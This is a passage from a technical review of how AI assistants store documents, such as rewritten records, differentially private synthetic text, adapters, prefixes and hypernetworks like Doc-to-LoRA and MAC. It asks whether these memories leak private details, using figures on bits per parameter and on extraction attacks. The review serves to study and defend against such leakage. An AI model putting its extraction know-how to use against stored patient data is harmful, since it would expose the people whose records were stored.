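The zero result covers only copied text, since an extraction counted only if the answer repeated at least ten tokens in a row. But the reviewer also removed some facts. In one example, the original described a 25-year-old woman who had been married for five years, had had an ectopic pregnancy and had lost a fallopian tube. The final version made all of these details vaguer. That may be acceptable in a record used only as an example for other patients, but the woman's own assistant would need to remember the details.

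The evidence that the rewritten records remained useful is also weak. Answers based on them scored 0.094 on ROUGE-L against real doctors' answers, compared with 0.079 for the originals and 0.077 with no records at all. Since even the original records barely raised the score, this measure can't show that rewriting preserved their value. The system still searches the original records and substitutes the rewritten version afterwards, so anyone who copied the whole store would get the originals.

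### Measuring meaning instead of wording

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much of a record's meaning survives rewriting. They split each record into single claims and gave an attacker paraphrases of three of them, to represent what a neighbour or colleague might know. The attacker used these to find the matching rewritten record, and a language model judged how much of the original's information the rewritten record still contained.

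On patient descriptions from medical exams, untouched records scored 85% on this test, the practical maximum. Records scored 74% after processing with Microsoft's commercial tool for removing personal identifiers, and 67% after GPT-4o removed sensitive details and the text was paraphrased. Artificial records from a model trained on the originals scored 48%. The paraphrased records seemed to retain only 17% when measured by word overlap, but that measure is a poor guide because it gave even untouched records only 29%.

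The same information made the records useful. A model answered 69% of the exam questions correctly with the original descriptions, 67% with the paraphrased ones and 44% with none. Paraphrasing therefore kept nearly all of the records' usefulness, but much of the leakage also remained.

Some systems replace sensitive words with labelled placeholders on the user's device, send only the redacted text to the remote store, and put the real values back locally. *DP-MemView* (2026) describes *MemPrivacy* (2026) as working this way. Someone who steals the remote store would then see a label instead of a diagnosis, for example, provided the detector recognized the diagnosis as sensitive. But the results for Microsoft's tool show that the words around a redaction can still reveal a great deal.

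### Artificial records with a mathematical limit

A stricter method is to generate the artificial records under differential privacy. When Xin and colleagues did this with a loose privacy limit, the information remaining fell from 48% to 10%. Accuracy on the exam questions fell to 42%, slightly below the accuracy with no patient description.

Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, preserved more by blending similar records. Their system, DP-SynRAG, groups records that share keywords and topics, and a language model rephrases a whole group into one new text. For each record d in the group S, the model scores every possible next token, given the text y written so far. The system limits each score to between −c and c and adds them up:

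z(S) = Σ clip(score(d, y)), summed over all d in S

It then picks the next token at random, favouring those with high totals. One record can change a total by at most c, so a name that is in only one record rarely appears in the output, while a disease that is in many records usually does.

Mori and colleagues tested this on artificial medical records about invented diseases, with three small models. When the store held the original records, 100 queries asking who had a given disease produced 81 to 90 leaks of patients' full names. With DP-SynRAG, they produced about one leak. Accuracy in naming the right disease fell from 85–87% to 61–67%.

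These averages combine very different results for common and rare diseases. On one model, accuracy was 79% for diseases that appeared in more than 150 records and below 1% for those in 30 or fewer. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a system that answered reliably about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the collection had it. The method could help a hospital share what it has learned from thousands of patients, but an assistant can't use it to remember one patient's lithium prescription, which may appear in a single letter.

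## How is a document turned into learned parameters?

To store a document as parameters, a system adjusts a small set of numbers until a frozen model that loads them can answer questions about the document without seeing it. An assistant could then remember a patient's lithium prescription without keeping the sentence that mentions it. But some model has to read the full text first, and operators often have reasons to keep it. Privacy therefore depends partly on who reads the document and what they keep.

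### Adapters, soft tokens and prefixes

A language model consists largely of matrices. Each matrix W multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, and passes on the result. An adapter leaves W unchanged and adds a correction:

W′ = W + αBA

Here A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix that returns its input unchanged, the rank is 1, A is the row (1, 2), B is the column (3, −1) and α is 0.5. For the input (1, 1), A gives 1 + 2 = 3. Multiplying B by 3 gives (9, −3), multiplying by α gives (4.5, −1.5), and the output changes from (1, 1) to (5.5, −0.5). For the input (2, −1), A gives 2 − 2 = 0, so the output stays at (2, −1). A therefore determines which inputs trigger the correction, and B determines what it adds.

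In an adapter made from the psychiatric clinic's letter, A might respond to questions about the patient's medication, and B might make "lithium" a more likely answer. Real adapters change many layers, and it is hard to identify which numbers hold a particular fact. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason why most deployed agents keep their memories in stores that people can inspect.

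The toy adapter has as many numbers as W, but real adapters have far fewer. A 4,096-by-14,336 matrix in Llama 3 8B has about 59 million numbers, and a rank-2 adapter for it has 36,864.

Soft tokens change the model's input instead of its matrices. A model normally looks up each word's vector in a fixed table. A soft token is a vector learned in training that usually matches no word in the table, and the system places it before the user's question. A learned key-value prefix supplies trained keys and values at every layer, as if the model had already read some text. It has the same format as an attention cache, so a server can load it the same way.

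### Training an adapter on each document

The obvious way to make an adapter is to train it to predict the document's text. But models trained this way can memorize a document and still fail to answer questions about it, as Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, note from earlier research. Their method adds two steps before training:

1. A language model rewrites the document in different words.
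2. The model writes three questions about the document, with answers.
3. Training joins the rewritten document, a question and its answer into one sequence, and adjusts the adapter to predict every token in it.

The third step minimizes

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability that the model assigns to it with the adapter loaded. The sum includes the tokens of the rewritten document, so that the adapter can learn facts that the three questions miss. Training therefore rewards the adapter for reproducing a whole text, even though that text is a paraphrase. A paraphrase of the clinic's letter would still contain the diagnosis and the drug, and probably the patient's name.

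When a question arrives, the system finds the three most relevant documents, adds their adapters together and loads the sum. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, Llama 3 8B with the adapters alone scored 36 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers. It scored 23 with ordinary RAG and 46 with the adapters and the text together, which gives an operator a reason to keep both. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama, however, the adapters scored 20 and ordinary RAG scored 27. Su, Yan and colleagues estimate that the method saves computation once a system answers more than twice as many questions as it has documents.

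The model no longer reads the text when it answers, but the system still needs the text for search. BM25, the search method, ranks documents by the words they share with the question, so it requires an index of each document's words. The rewrites and question-answer pairs used for training are also readable copies of the content, so deleting the letter protects very little if those files remain on disk.

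Variants of this method store the content differently. In *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a small set of adapters on the whole collection and record how to mix them for each document, so the parameters holding one patient's letter also hold other patients' letters. DyPRAG, described in *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), creates an adapter only after the search has found a document, so the stored memory is still the document or its embedding, and the adapter is a temporary aid to answering.

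### Imitating the answers of a model that can see the text

Context distillation trains the new parameters to reproduce the effect of having the document in view. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the document c and a question x, while the student receives only the question and has the trainable parameters loaded. Training minimizes

KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_c(y | x) )

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer y, p_c is the student's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, suppose the teacher, having read the letter, gives "lithium" a probability of 0.9 and "valproate" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and training reduces it by moving the student towards "lithium".

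If distillation worked perfectly for every query, the student would match the teacher even when asked to repeat the letter, and the memory would leak as much as the text. Any protection must therefore come from the student failing to match the teacher, which may happen because training covers only some queries or because the parameters have limited capacity.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) used distillation to store texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens as learned prefixes. The system cuts the text into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and has the model hold a conversation with itself about each piece. General prompts vary the activity, such as summarizing or asking questions. The system then trains the prefix on these conversations and leaves the model unchanged. On LongHealth, a benchmark of patient records, the prefixes matched the accuracy the model achieved with the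 full text in view, while taking up to 10 times less computer memory. On questions about research papers, they took up to 100 times less. Preparing a prefix for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

Before settling on this method, the researchers trained a prefix to predict the raw text of financial filings. The prefix memorized the filings almost perfectly while using 107 times less memory than an ordinary attention cache. The researchers abandoned this version because it answered other kinds of questions badly, not because it had memorized the text. A compact prefix can therefore hold a long text nearly word for word if trained to do so.

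The starting point of training may also matter for privacy. The researchers begin with the attention cache of the document's opening tokens and then adjust it. Luo and colleagues' attacks could turn an unadjusted cache of this kind back into text, and it is unclear how much of the opening an attacker could still recover after training. An operator could avoid the risk by starting from the cache of unrelated tokens, but in the researchers' tests on LongHealth this lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 51.3%. Starting from random numbers lowered it to 29.9%.

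Prefixes also worked better than adapters of similar size. Making the adapters larger lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.7% to 45.3%, while making the prefixes larger lowered it only to 54.3%.

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained on different kinds of material, using stories and the LongHealth patient records. One set learned only to predict the answers to generated questions, and another learned to predict the raw text. With no document text in context, the question-trained adapters scored about 19 to 26 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the words shared in order with a reference answer. This was about 13 points above the model without an adapter for the stories, and 15 to 21 points above it for the patient records. The adapters trained on raw text scored little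 better than the model without an adapter. The question-trained adapters added little when most of the document was still in the attention cache.

Together with the failed prefixes, this suggests that the training material strongly affects what a parameter memory can leak. A memory trained on raw text tends to keep exact wording, while one trained on questions tends to keep facts that the model can use. A developer who wants a good assistant will therefore train on questions. That may reduce verbatim copying, but it also trains the memory to reveal the diagnosis when someone asks for it.

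### Early hypernetworks

Training a separate memory for each document is slow. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters, avoids this. Developers train it once on many documents. It then converts each new document into parameters in a single pass.

Tack and colleagues, whose paper suggested compression as a privacy measure, built an early system of this kind, Memory of Amortized Contexts (MAC). It has three trainable parts:

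- An encoder g reads a document dₖ of up to 512 tokens and converts it into a memory φₖ = g(dₖ). With most of the models they tested, each memory consisted of 24 soft tokens, which the system expands into keys and values for every layer.
- A smaller encoder converts the user's question x into vectors of the same kind.
- An aggregation network h compares the question with all the memories in the bank and blends them into one, φ\* = h(x, {φ₁, …, φ_K}).

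The frozen language model then answers the question with φ\* loaded. During training, the system receives documents with questions x and correct answers y, and adjusts all three parts together to minimize

−log P(y | x, φ\*)

averaged over the questions. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps the model answer, and nothing in the objective penalizes it for keeping private details. Blending also affects access control. The aggregation network considers the whole bank for every question, so an operator of a shared bank would have to remove the memories that a user may not access before this step.

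MAC outperformed earlier methods that retrained the model on each new document, and it forgot less. After storing another 1,400 documents, it retained 96% of its score on the first 200, compared with 71% for CaMeLS, the best-known alternative. But MAC was much less accurate than retrieving the text. On questions about old newspaper articles, Llama 2 7B gave exactly the right answer 20.1% of the time with MAC. With BM25 search, it did so 48.5% of the time when given one document and 64.7% when given five. Training MAC at higher numerical precision raised its score only to 21.5%.

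A memory that supports fewer than half as many correct answers as the text will probably leak less, but an operator could get a similar benefit by storing fewer documents. Newer hypernetworks come closer to the accuracy of reading the text, so they are a better test of whether compression itself reduces leakage.

### Doc-to-LoRA

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, February 2026), a paper by researchers led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, introduced a hypernetwork that generates adapters. The frozen language model first processes the document, producing a list of numbers for every token at every layer. A longer document produces more lists, but an adapter must have a fixed shape. The hypernetwork therefore uses a Perceiver, which extracts information from an input of any length with a fixed number of learned queries. At each layer, eight queries produce eight vectors, and each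 vector becomes one row of A and one column of B, giving an adapter of rank 8.

The system cuts long documents into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and makes an adapter for each. It then joins them along the rank, stacking the rows of the A matrices and placing the columns of the B matrices side by side. Multiplying the joined matrices gives the sum of the separate corrections:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

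The memory's capacity grows with the document's length. A document of three chunks gets an adapter of rank 24, while the clinic's letter fits in one chunk and gets rank 8. Other systems combine separate documents. *Latent Merger* (2026) does this before the hypernetwork generates the final adapter.

The training objective is context distillation, averaged over many documents:

min over φ of E[ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ₊H(c)(y | x) ) ]

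θ is the frozen model, H(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork produces for document c, and φ is the hypernetwork's parameters, the only ones trained. The training set contained about 3.2 million passages, mostly educational web pages, with ten generated questions for each web page. Once trained, the hypernetwork converted a document in under a second. Ordinary distillation took more than 100 seconds because it generated questions and trained on them for every document.

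The researchers tested exact recall by hiding a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long irrelevant text. They made an adapter from the text and asked the model for the number without showing it the text. Recall was nearly perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although they had trained the hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens and the model's context window was only about 8,000.

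A four-digit number resembles a PIN, so this test is relevant to privacy. It shows that an adapter written in one pass can store an exact secret. But the researchers had trained this hypernetwork on 640,000 examples of the same task, with the same question as the test, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose hypernetwork would preserve every number in a clinic's letter.

The general-purpose version was trained on varied passages and questions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages, it achieved 82.5% of the score that the model got with the passage in its context. On long documents, this relative score was about 85% on one benchmark but only about half on two others. In a separate comparison, doubling the rank of each adapter to 16 raised the relative score on SQuAD from 81% to 90%, so some of the shortfall comes from the choice of adapter size.

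Doc-to-LoRA scored lower in a later comparison. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained it with a different base model and different data. Its F1 score on SQuAD was 29.6, compared with 71.1 for the model with the passage in view and 15.1 for the model with neither passage nor adapter. Their own hypernetwork, CLIK, scored 46.3. Doc-to-LoRA's F1 score was low mainly because its answers contained many extra words. Its answers included 79.1% of the words in the correct answers, close to the 89.6% for the model that could read the passage.

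Extra words would not stop an attacker from finding a diagnosis in an answer, so the share of the correct words that the answer includes is the better measure of leakage. However, longer answers are also more likely to include the right word by luck. By this measure, both hypernetworks preserved most of the answers in the passages.

An adapter also affects answers to questions unrelated to its document. Charakorn and colleagues gave a model an adapter made from a book chapter and asked it unrelated SQuAD questions. It scored 0.126 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.175 when it had the chapter as text. They suggest that the hypernetwork had learned to make adapters as if every question would concern the stored document. If so, an assistant with the clinic's letter loaded might be more likely to mention lithium in a message to the landlord, but the experiment did not test for such disclosures.

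### Where the plain text remains

All of these methods need the text at the start. The table shows which model reads it and what an operator has to protect or delete afterwards.

| Method | What reads the document | Readable text left over | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric RAG (Su, Yan and colleagues) | The answering model, by default | A search index of the document's words, plus rewrites, questions and answers from training | One adapter per document |
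| Cartridges (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | The answering model, many times | Generated conversations about the document | One prefix per collection or long document |
| MAC (Tack and colleagues) | A separate, smaller encoder | None needed for answering | Usually 24 soft tokens per document |
| Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn and colleagues) | The answering model, once | None needed for answering | One adapter, which grows with the document |

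Even when answering does not require the text, operators may want to keep it. A parameter memory usually works only with the model it was made for, so replacing the model means encoding every document again. Correcting one fact is also easier in text. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) cites both problems as reasons for storing raw dialogue instead of parameters. According to *vSFT* (2026), an advantage of hypernetworks is that people can store and edit memories in ordinary language and convert them into adapters only when needed. A system that keeps the text in this way is as exposed to theft as a text store.

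Accuracy is another reason to keep the text. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork for a model with 284 billion parameters. They expect the most important practical use to be loading the adapter alongside the document.

If the provider encoded the document and the operator then deletes the text, training files and backups, someone who later steals the stored data gets only the learned parameters. But the provider had access to the text during encoding, when a dishonest employee or an intruder could have copied it, or a forgotten log could have recorded it.

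Encoding the letter on the patient's own device removes that exposure. MAC's design would suit this because its encoder is separate from the model that answers. Doc-to-LoRA normally uses the answering model to read the document, so the device would need a copy of that model, which the provider of a closed commercial model is unlikely to supply. A different model can read the document instead, but when Charakorn and colleagues tried this with a model trained on both images and text, the relative score on SQuAD fell from 81% to 71%. Computing power is less of an obstacle for hypernetworks. In its slower setting, Doc-to-LoRA needed about 4 to 5 gigabytes of extra memory to convert long documents for a 2-billion-parameter model, far less than a Cartridge requires.

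If the letter is encoded on the device, the provider still has the parameters and a model that can load them, so it can query the parameters however it likes. It also sees the patient's questions. A patient who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium discloses the prescription even if the memory bank leaks nothing. If the device also runs the model that answers, the provider receives nothing, but that would also be true if the device stored the letter as text.

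Hospitals that want to share knowledge face a similar problem, and *FedMosaic* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for such cases. Each institution keeps its documents and trains adapters on its own machines. To save space, it groups up to 5 or 10 related documents into one adapter and learns a mask for each document that switches on only part of that adapter. A central server sends every question to all the institutions, and each one searches its own text and returns relevance scores and masks. The server chooses the best matches, requests their adapters and combines them to answer. This improved accuracy by 10.9% on average compared with a range of other methods.

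The server never receives a document, but it does receive relevance scores and adapters, which can reveal information about the documents. A high relevance score suggests that a hospital holds a record matching the question, which could be sensitive for a rare disease. The server also gets the adapter for the whole group, so a question about one patient's letter can give it parameters trained on several other letters. And because it runs the same base model as the hospitals, it can query the model with those adapters loaded.

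Liang and colleagues require that no plain-text document leave the institution that holds it. Their system would meet this requirement even if someone could recover every fact in the documents from the adapters. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) also presents adapters from a hypernetwork as a way to protect documents. Whether adapters do protect them depends on what someone who has the adapters can recover.

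## Are learned parameters too small to hold the original text?

Learned parameters are usually more than large enough to hold the original text. An adapter made from a two-page letter can take up hundreds of times more storage than the letter, and researchers have trained a single soft token to reproduce more than 1,400 tokens of text exactly. Learned memories often lose a document's wording, but whether they do depends more on how developers train them than on their size.

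### Fewer tokens but more bytes

In research on language-model memory, compression usually means giving the model fewer tokens to process, which saves computation. But only a limit on the number of bits stored would limit how much information a memory can hold. A memory can use few tokens and still contain many bits, because a soft token takes up one position in the model's input, like an ordinary word, but consists of thousands of numbers.

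Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that Charakorn and colleagues built to turn documents into adapters, is a good example. For the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B, it makes a rank-8 correction to one matrix in each layer. This matrix, the down-projection, converts a list of 9,216 numbers into one of 2,304. The adapter therefore contains

8 × (2,304 + 9,216) × 26 = 2,396,160 numbers

or 4.8 MB at 16 bits each. A 512-token passage of English takes up about 2.4 KB as plain text, so the "compressed" form is about 2,000 times larger. The adapter is the same size for any document of up to 8,000 tokens. It is about 850 times larger than the psychiatric clinic's 1,200-token letter, and still about 130 times larger than a text that fills the whole 8,000 tokens.

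The adapter holds less information than its size suggests, because the hypernetwork computes all its numbers from a smaller set, called a latent. In the Qwen3-4B version described in *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku, 2026), the latent has eight vectors of 512 numbers for each of 36 layers, or 147,456 numbers in total. The same linear formula converts every document's latent into its adapter, so the adapter can't contain more information about the document than the latent does. For search, Mansuri and colleagues average the eight vectors in each layer, which leaves 18,432 numbers.

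The size of a plain text file also overstates how much information it holds, because much of the text is predictable. Arithmetic coding uses a language model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), the small model Pythia-160M shrank books to about a seventh of their size this way, while the standard compression program zlib only halved them.

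| Form of a 512-token passage | Size | Compared with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M | 0.35 KB | 0.15 times |
| Plain text | 2.4 KB | 1 |
| Averaged latent, Qwen3-4B | 37 KB | 15 times |
| Full latent, Qwen3-4B | 295 KB | 120 times |
| Adapter, Gemma 2 2B | 4.8 MB | 2,000 times |

### How many bits an adapter can hold

A file's size sets only an upper limit, since a network may use its numbers inefficiently. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much networks actually store by training small models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), the number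 of memorized bits is

m(x) = 704 − log₂(1/p(x))

or zero if this is negative. As the researchers added more sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add memory.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the Gemma adapter could hold about 1.1 MB, enough for 450 such passages as plain text. But the 3.6-bit figure may not apply to adapters. Morris and colleagues trained every parameter of their models from scratch for a million steps. A hypernetwork writes an adapter in a single pass, and the adapter has to work through a frozen network. Estimates also vary with the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, based on artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*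 (2026) found about 0.8 with a different model and training setup.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026) ran the same kind of test on adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter on a very small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models, where the figure was still rising when training stopped. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, adapters on MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on attention layers stored 0.53. Doc-to-LoRA modifies MLP layers, which have the highest capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, its Gemma adapter could hold 600 KB, or 250 passages.

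*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that capacity increases with rank, so an operator who raises the rank to get better answers also gives the adapter more room for private details.

A generated adapter probably holds much less than a trained one of the same size. *Latent Merger* found that generated adapters concentrate their strength in fewer directions than trained ones, and that they resemble each other more across documents. What the adapters share can't help reconstruct a particular document. But the 512-token passage needs only about 2,800 bits after arithmetic coding, so it would fit unless the adapter's capacity were more than about 1,700 times lower than 2 bits per parameter.

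Devine and colleagues test generated adapters more directly. They measure how well the model predicts a document with only the adapter loaded, then compare this with how well the unmodified model predicts it. The comparison is necessary because a large model can guess much of an ordinary text without having seen it.

### How one vector can hold 1,568 tokens

Kuratov and colleagues tested how much text fits into a single soft token. They placed a trainable vector in front of a text, kept the language model frozen, and adjusted the vector in up to 5,000 steps until the model predicted each token correctly. To read the text back, they gave the model only the vector and let it generate text from there. Each text needed its own training run, which took 10 to 20 minutes for long texts on larger models.

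Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens from a single vector, with at least 99% of tokens correct. The vector replaces 1,568 tokens with one, but it takes up more space than the text. Its 4,096 numbers take up 8.2 KB, while the text takes up about 6.6 KB.

The limit depends on how predictable the text is, not on its length. If H is the total number of bits the model needs to encode the text, the vector's contribution is

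C = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector)

For Llama 3.1 8B, the vector's capacity C was about 4,900 bits. The vector could reproduce a text that needed fewer bits than this. If a text needed more, the vector still supplied about 4,900 bits, and the rest of the text remained uncertain. The results were almost the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model was not simply reproducing its training data. One vector could even store 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

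The 99% figure comes from a test in which the model sees the correct preceding text before predicting each token. An attacker would not have that text, and one wrong word early on can cause errors in the text that follows. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) repeated the experiment without this help, and average accuracy fell to about 40%, with most attempts recovering either nearly all of the text or almost none of it. In another of the paper's tests, almost all the errors were in the first two tokens, so an attacker who guessed the opening words might still recover much of the rest.

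Tarasov and colleagues then trained the vector on one more token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced all the text so far. With Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered an average of 1,438 tokens without error from the vector alone. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions raised that average to 1,697, and raised the average for the smaller model SmolLM2 from 335 to 957. These limits therefore partly reflect the search method, and a better method could exceed them.

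The texts recovered exactly with Llama 3.1 8B contained about 3 bits per token. If the clinic's letter were equally predictable, it would contain about 3,700 bits and fit into one soft token. MAC, whose designers proposed compression as a privacy measure, usually has 24 soft tokens to store at most 512 tokens of text. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of soft tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues stored 7,168 tokens of text in 16 of them using a model with only 1 billion parameters. MAC's small number of soft tokens is therefore no evidence that it discards the wording.

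MAC probably loses some of the wording despite having room for it, because its encoder has to produce the soft tokens in one pass. *CoRoVA* (2025) describes an attempt to train a network to produce vectors like those of Kuratov and colleagues, which failed because the same text could correspond to widely separated vectors and a small change to a vector often produced a completely different text. Kuratov and colleagues put the practical limit for lossless encoders at about 10 tokens per vector, and MAC stores up to 21.

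Vectors trained for exact recall also make poor memories. When Tarasov and colleagues loaded one, the model almost completely lost its ability to write correct answers on other tasks. *Memory Tokens* (2025) also demonstrated exact recall from a single trained vector, but a developer building an assistant would have little reason to store documents this way. These experiments refute the argument that a few vectors are too small to hold a letter, but they don't show how much of the letter a useful memory would contain.

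### Compressors trained to restore their input

Some practical systems learn to reproduce the original text. The In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE) condenses a text into a smaller number of vectors, called memory slots, and is trained in part by having a frozen model reconstruct the text from them. *LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares ICAE with its own system on LongMemEval, the benchmark of long chat histories.

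| Original tokens per stored vector | All questions answered correctly | Questions about specific facts the user stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | 49.0% | 94.6% |
| 4.1 | 45.2% | 54.8% |
| 9.0 | 31.8% | 38.1% |
| 17.3 | 17.4% | 20.9% |

The test scored answers rather than wording, but answers to questions about specific facts depend on details such as names and dates. At the mildest compression, the overall score barely fell, while the score on these questions fell by almost half. At 17 tokens per vector, the model still answered a fifth of them correctly, which would leak far too much if they were about diagnoses.

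LatentPress answered 93.8% of the questions about specific facts at an average compression of 7.7 times. It did so by compressing only the assistant's replies and leaving the user's messages as ordinary token embeddings, one vector per token. These vectors come from the model's vocabulary table, so a thief with a copy of the model could look up every word of those messages. An operator could truthfully describe this memory as compressed vectors with no readable text, even though it contained everything the user had typed.

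*R³Mem* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory that runs in both directions. The forward pass condenses documents into paragraphs, sentences and finally key names and terms, and the backward pass is trained to expand these into the original text. The network's layers are mathematically reversible, but that doesn't guarantee exact recovery, because many documents could produce the same short list of names. The main tests measured perplexity and answer quality, not how much text the system restored word for word.

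Training R³Mem to restore text also improved its language modeling. When Wang and colleagues removed this backward part of the training, perplexity on books rose from 5.21 to 6.41. Developers may therefore train a memory to reproduce documents just to improve its performance. Hypernetworks can also learn to reproduce text, and the training of *SHINE* (2026), which generates adapters, includes a reconstruction task.

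Mansuri and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of training preserves more of the wording. They blended the stored forms of two physics papers and asked the model for an abstract of the combined topic. With ICAE, 73% of the words in the output also appeared in the source papers. With Doc-to-LoRA, which learns to imitate answers instead of restoring text, 56% did, about the same as when the model could read both papers. These percentages include common words and technical terms, so they are not extraction rates.

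### What a strict limit on bits would do

Suppose a system really did store each letter in only b bits. There would be at most 2ᵇ different memories, so no method of reading them could return more than 2ᵇ different letters. If N letters are equally likely, the chance of recovering the right one exactly is at most

2ᵇ / N

The clinic's letter contains about 3,700 bits of information and the memory holds only 1,000, so the chance of recovering the whole letter exactly is effectively zero. Better attacks could not change that unless the attacker already knew much of the letter.

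The limit must be smaller than the letter's information content, which is much less than its file size. A memory of 1,000 bytes is less than a fifth of the letter's size as plain text, but it holds 8,000 bits, more than twice what the letter needs if the attacker has a good language model. Highly predictable documents need even less. If a clinic sends every patient the same form letter and changes only the name and date, a few dozen bits are enough to restore one patient's letter word for word.

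Short secrets also need very little space. A four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, one diagnosis out of 1,000 contains 10, and one name out of a million contains 20. Together they take up less than six bytes. A 1,000-bit memory would lose most of the letter's wording but could hold all three details more than 20 times over. A system trained to answer questions would probably keep these details, and Charakorn and colleagues' adapters preserved a four-digit number when trained for that task.

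Small size alone would protect a PIN only if the memory could hold almost nothing. A three-bit memory raises an attacker's best chance of guessing the PIN from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000, which is reasonably safe, but it can record the answers to only three yes-or-no questions.

An adapter can also store part of a secret. Tan and colleagues planted random numbers in the training data of an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, about the size of the Gemma adapter, and measured how many bits of each number it retained after three passes through the data. An eight-digit number contains 26.4 bits. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, which leaves an attacker with millions of possibilities, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times, which leaves about six. These figures describe what the adapter contains, and a real attacker might extract less. An adapter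 trained by reinforcement learning stored none of the secrets, because that method rewards only answers the model happens to produce, but the document memories described so far don't use reinforcement learning.

The adapter had room for millions of bits, so too little training, rather than a lack of space, explains why it lost the number that appeared once. Systems that generate many questions about a document repeat its main facts during training. In the clinic's letter, the diagnosis and the drug would come up repeatedly, while a reference number at the bottom of the page might come up once or not at all.

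## What has been recovered from documents stored as parameters?

There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. An attack on one system that turns documents into adapters recovered almost none of the text. In a second system, the adapter supplied about three-quarters of the information needed to reproduce a 512-token passage. In a third, a model with the adapter loaded described its document well enough to single it out from 100 candidates in 92% of cases. Few researchers have looked for such leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and found only seven that mainly measured whether an attacker could rebuild documents by some route other than the system's answers. It cites just one of the seven for documents compressed into adapters.

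### An attack that recovered very little

The main evidence that adapters protect text comes from DistilledPRAG, the hypernetwork described in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It is meant to let a model in the cloud answer questions about documents without receiving their text. An encoder reads the retrieved documents, and a trained generator turns the encoder's output into a single rank-2 adapter. In the model's input, a special mask token replaces each token of the documents. The mask token has a fixed embedding, drawn at random to resemble those of ordinary words, so it carries no information about any document. The mask tokens keep the input in the layout the model expects, and removing them lowered the average F1 score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 28.3 to 23.3. The cloud provider can still tell how long the documents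 are from the number of mask tokens.

The researchers trained the generator on 30,000 Wikipedia documents and about 289,000 generated questions. Training rewarded the model for correct answers and for imitating the output probabilities and hidden states of a copy of itself that could read the documents. Across four question-answering benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged an F1 score of 36.1 with these adapters and 33.8 with the documents in its context. On PopQA, however, which tests recall of single facts, it scored 25.6 with the adapters and 33.0 with the documents.

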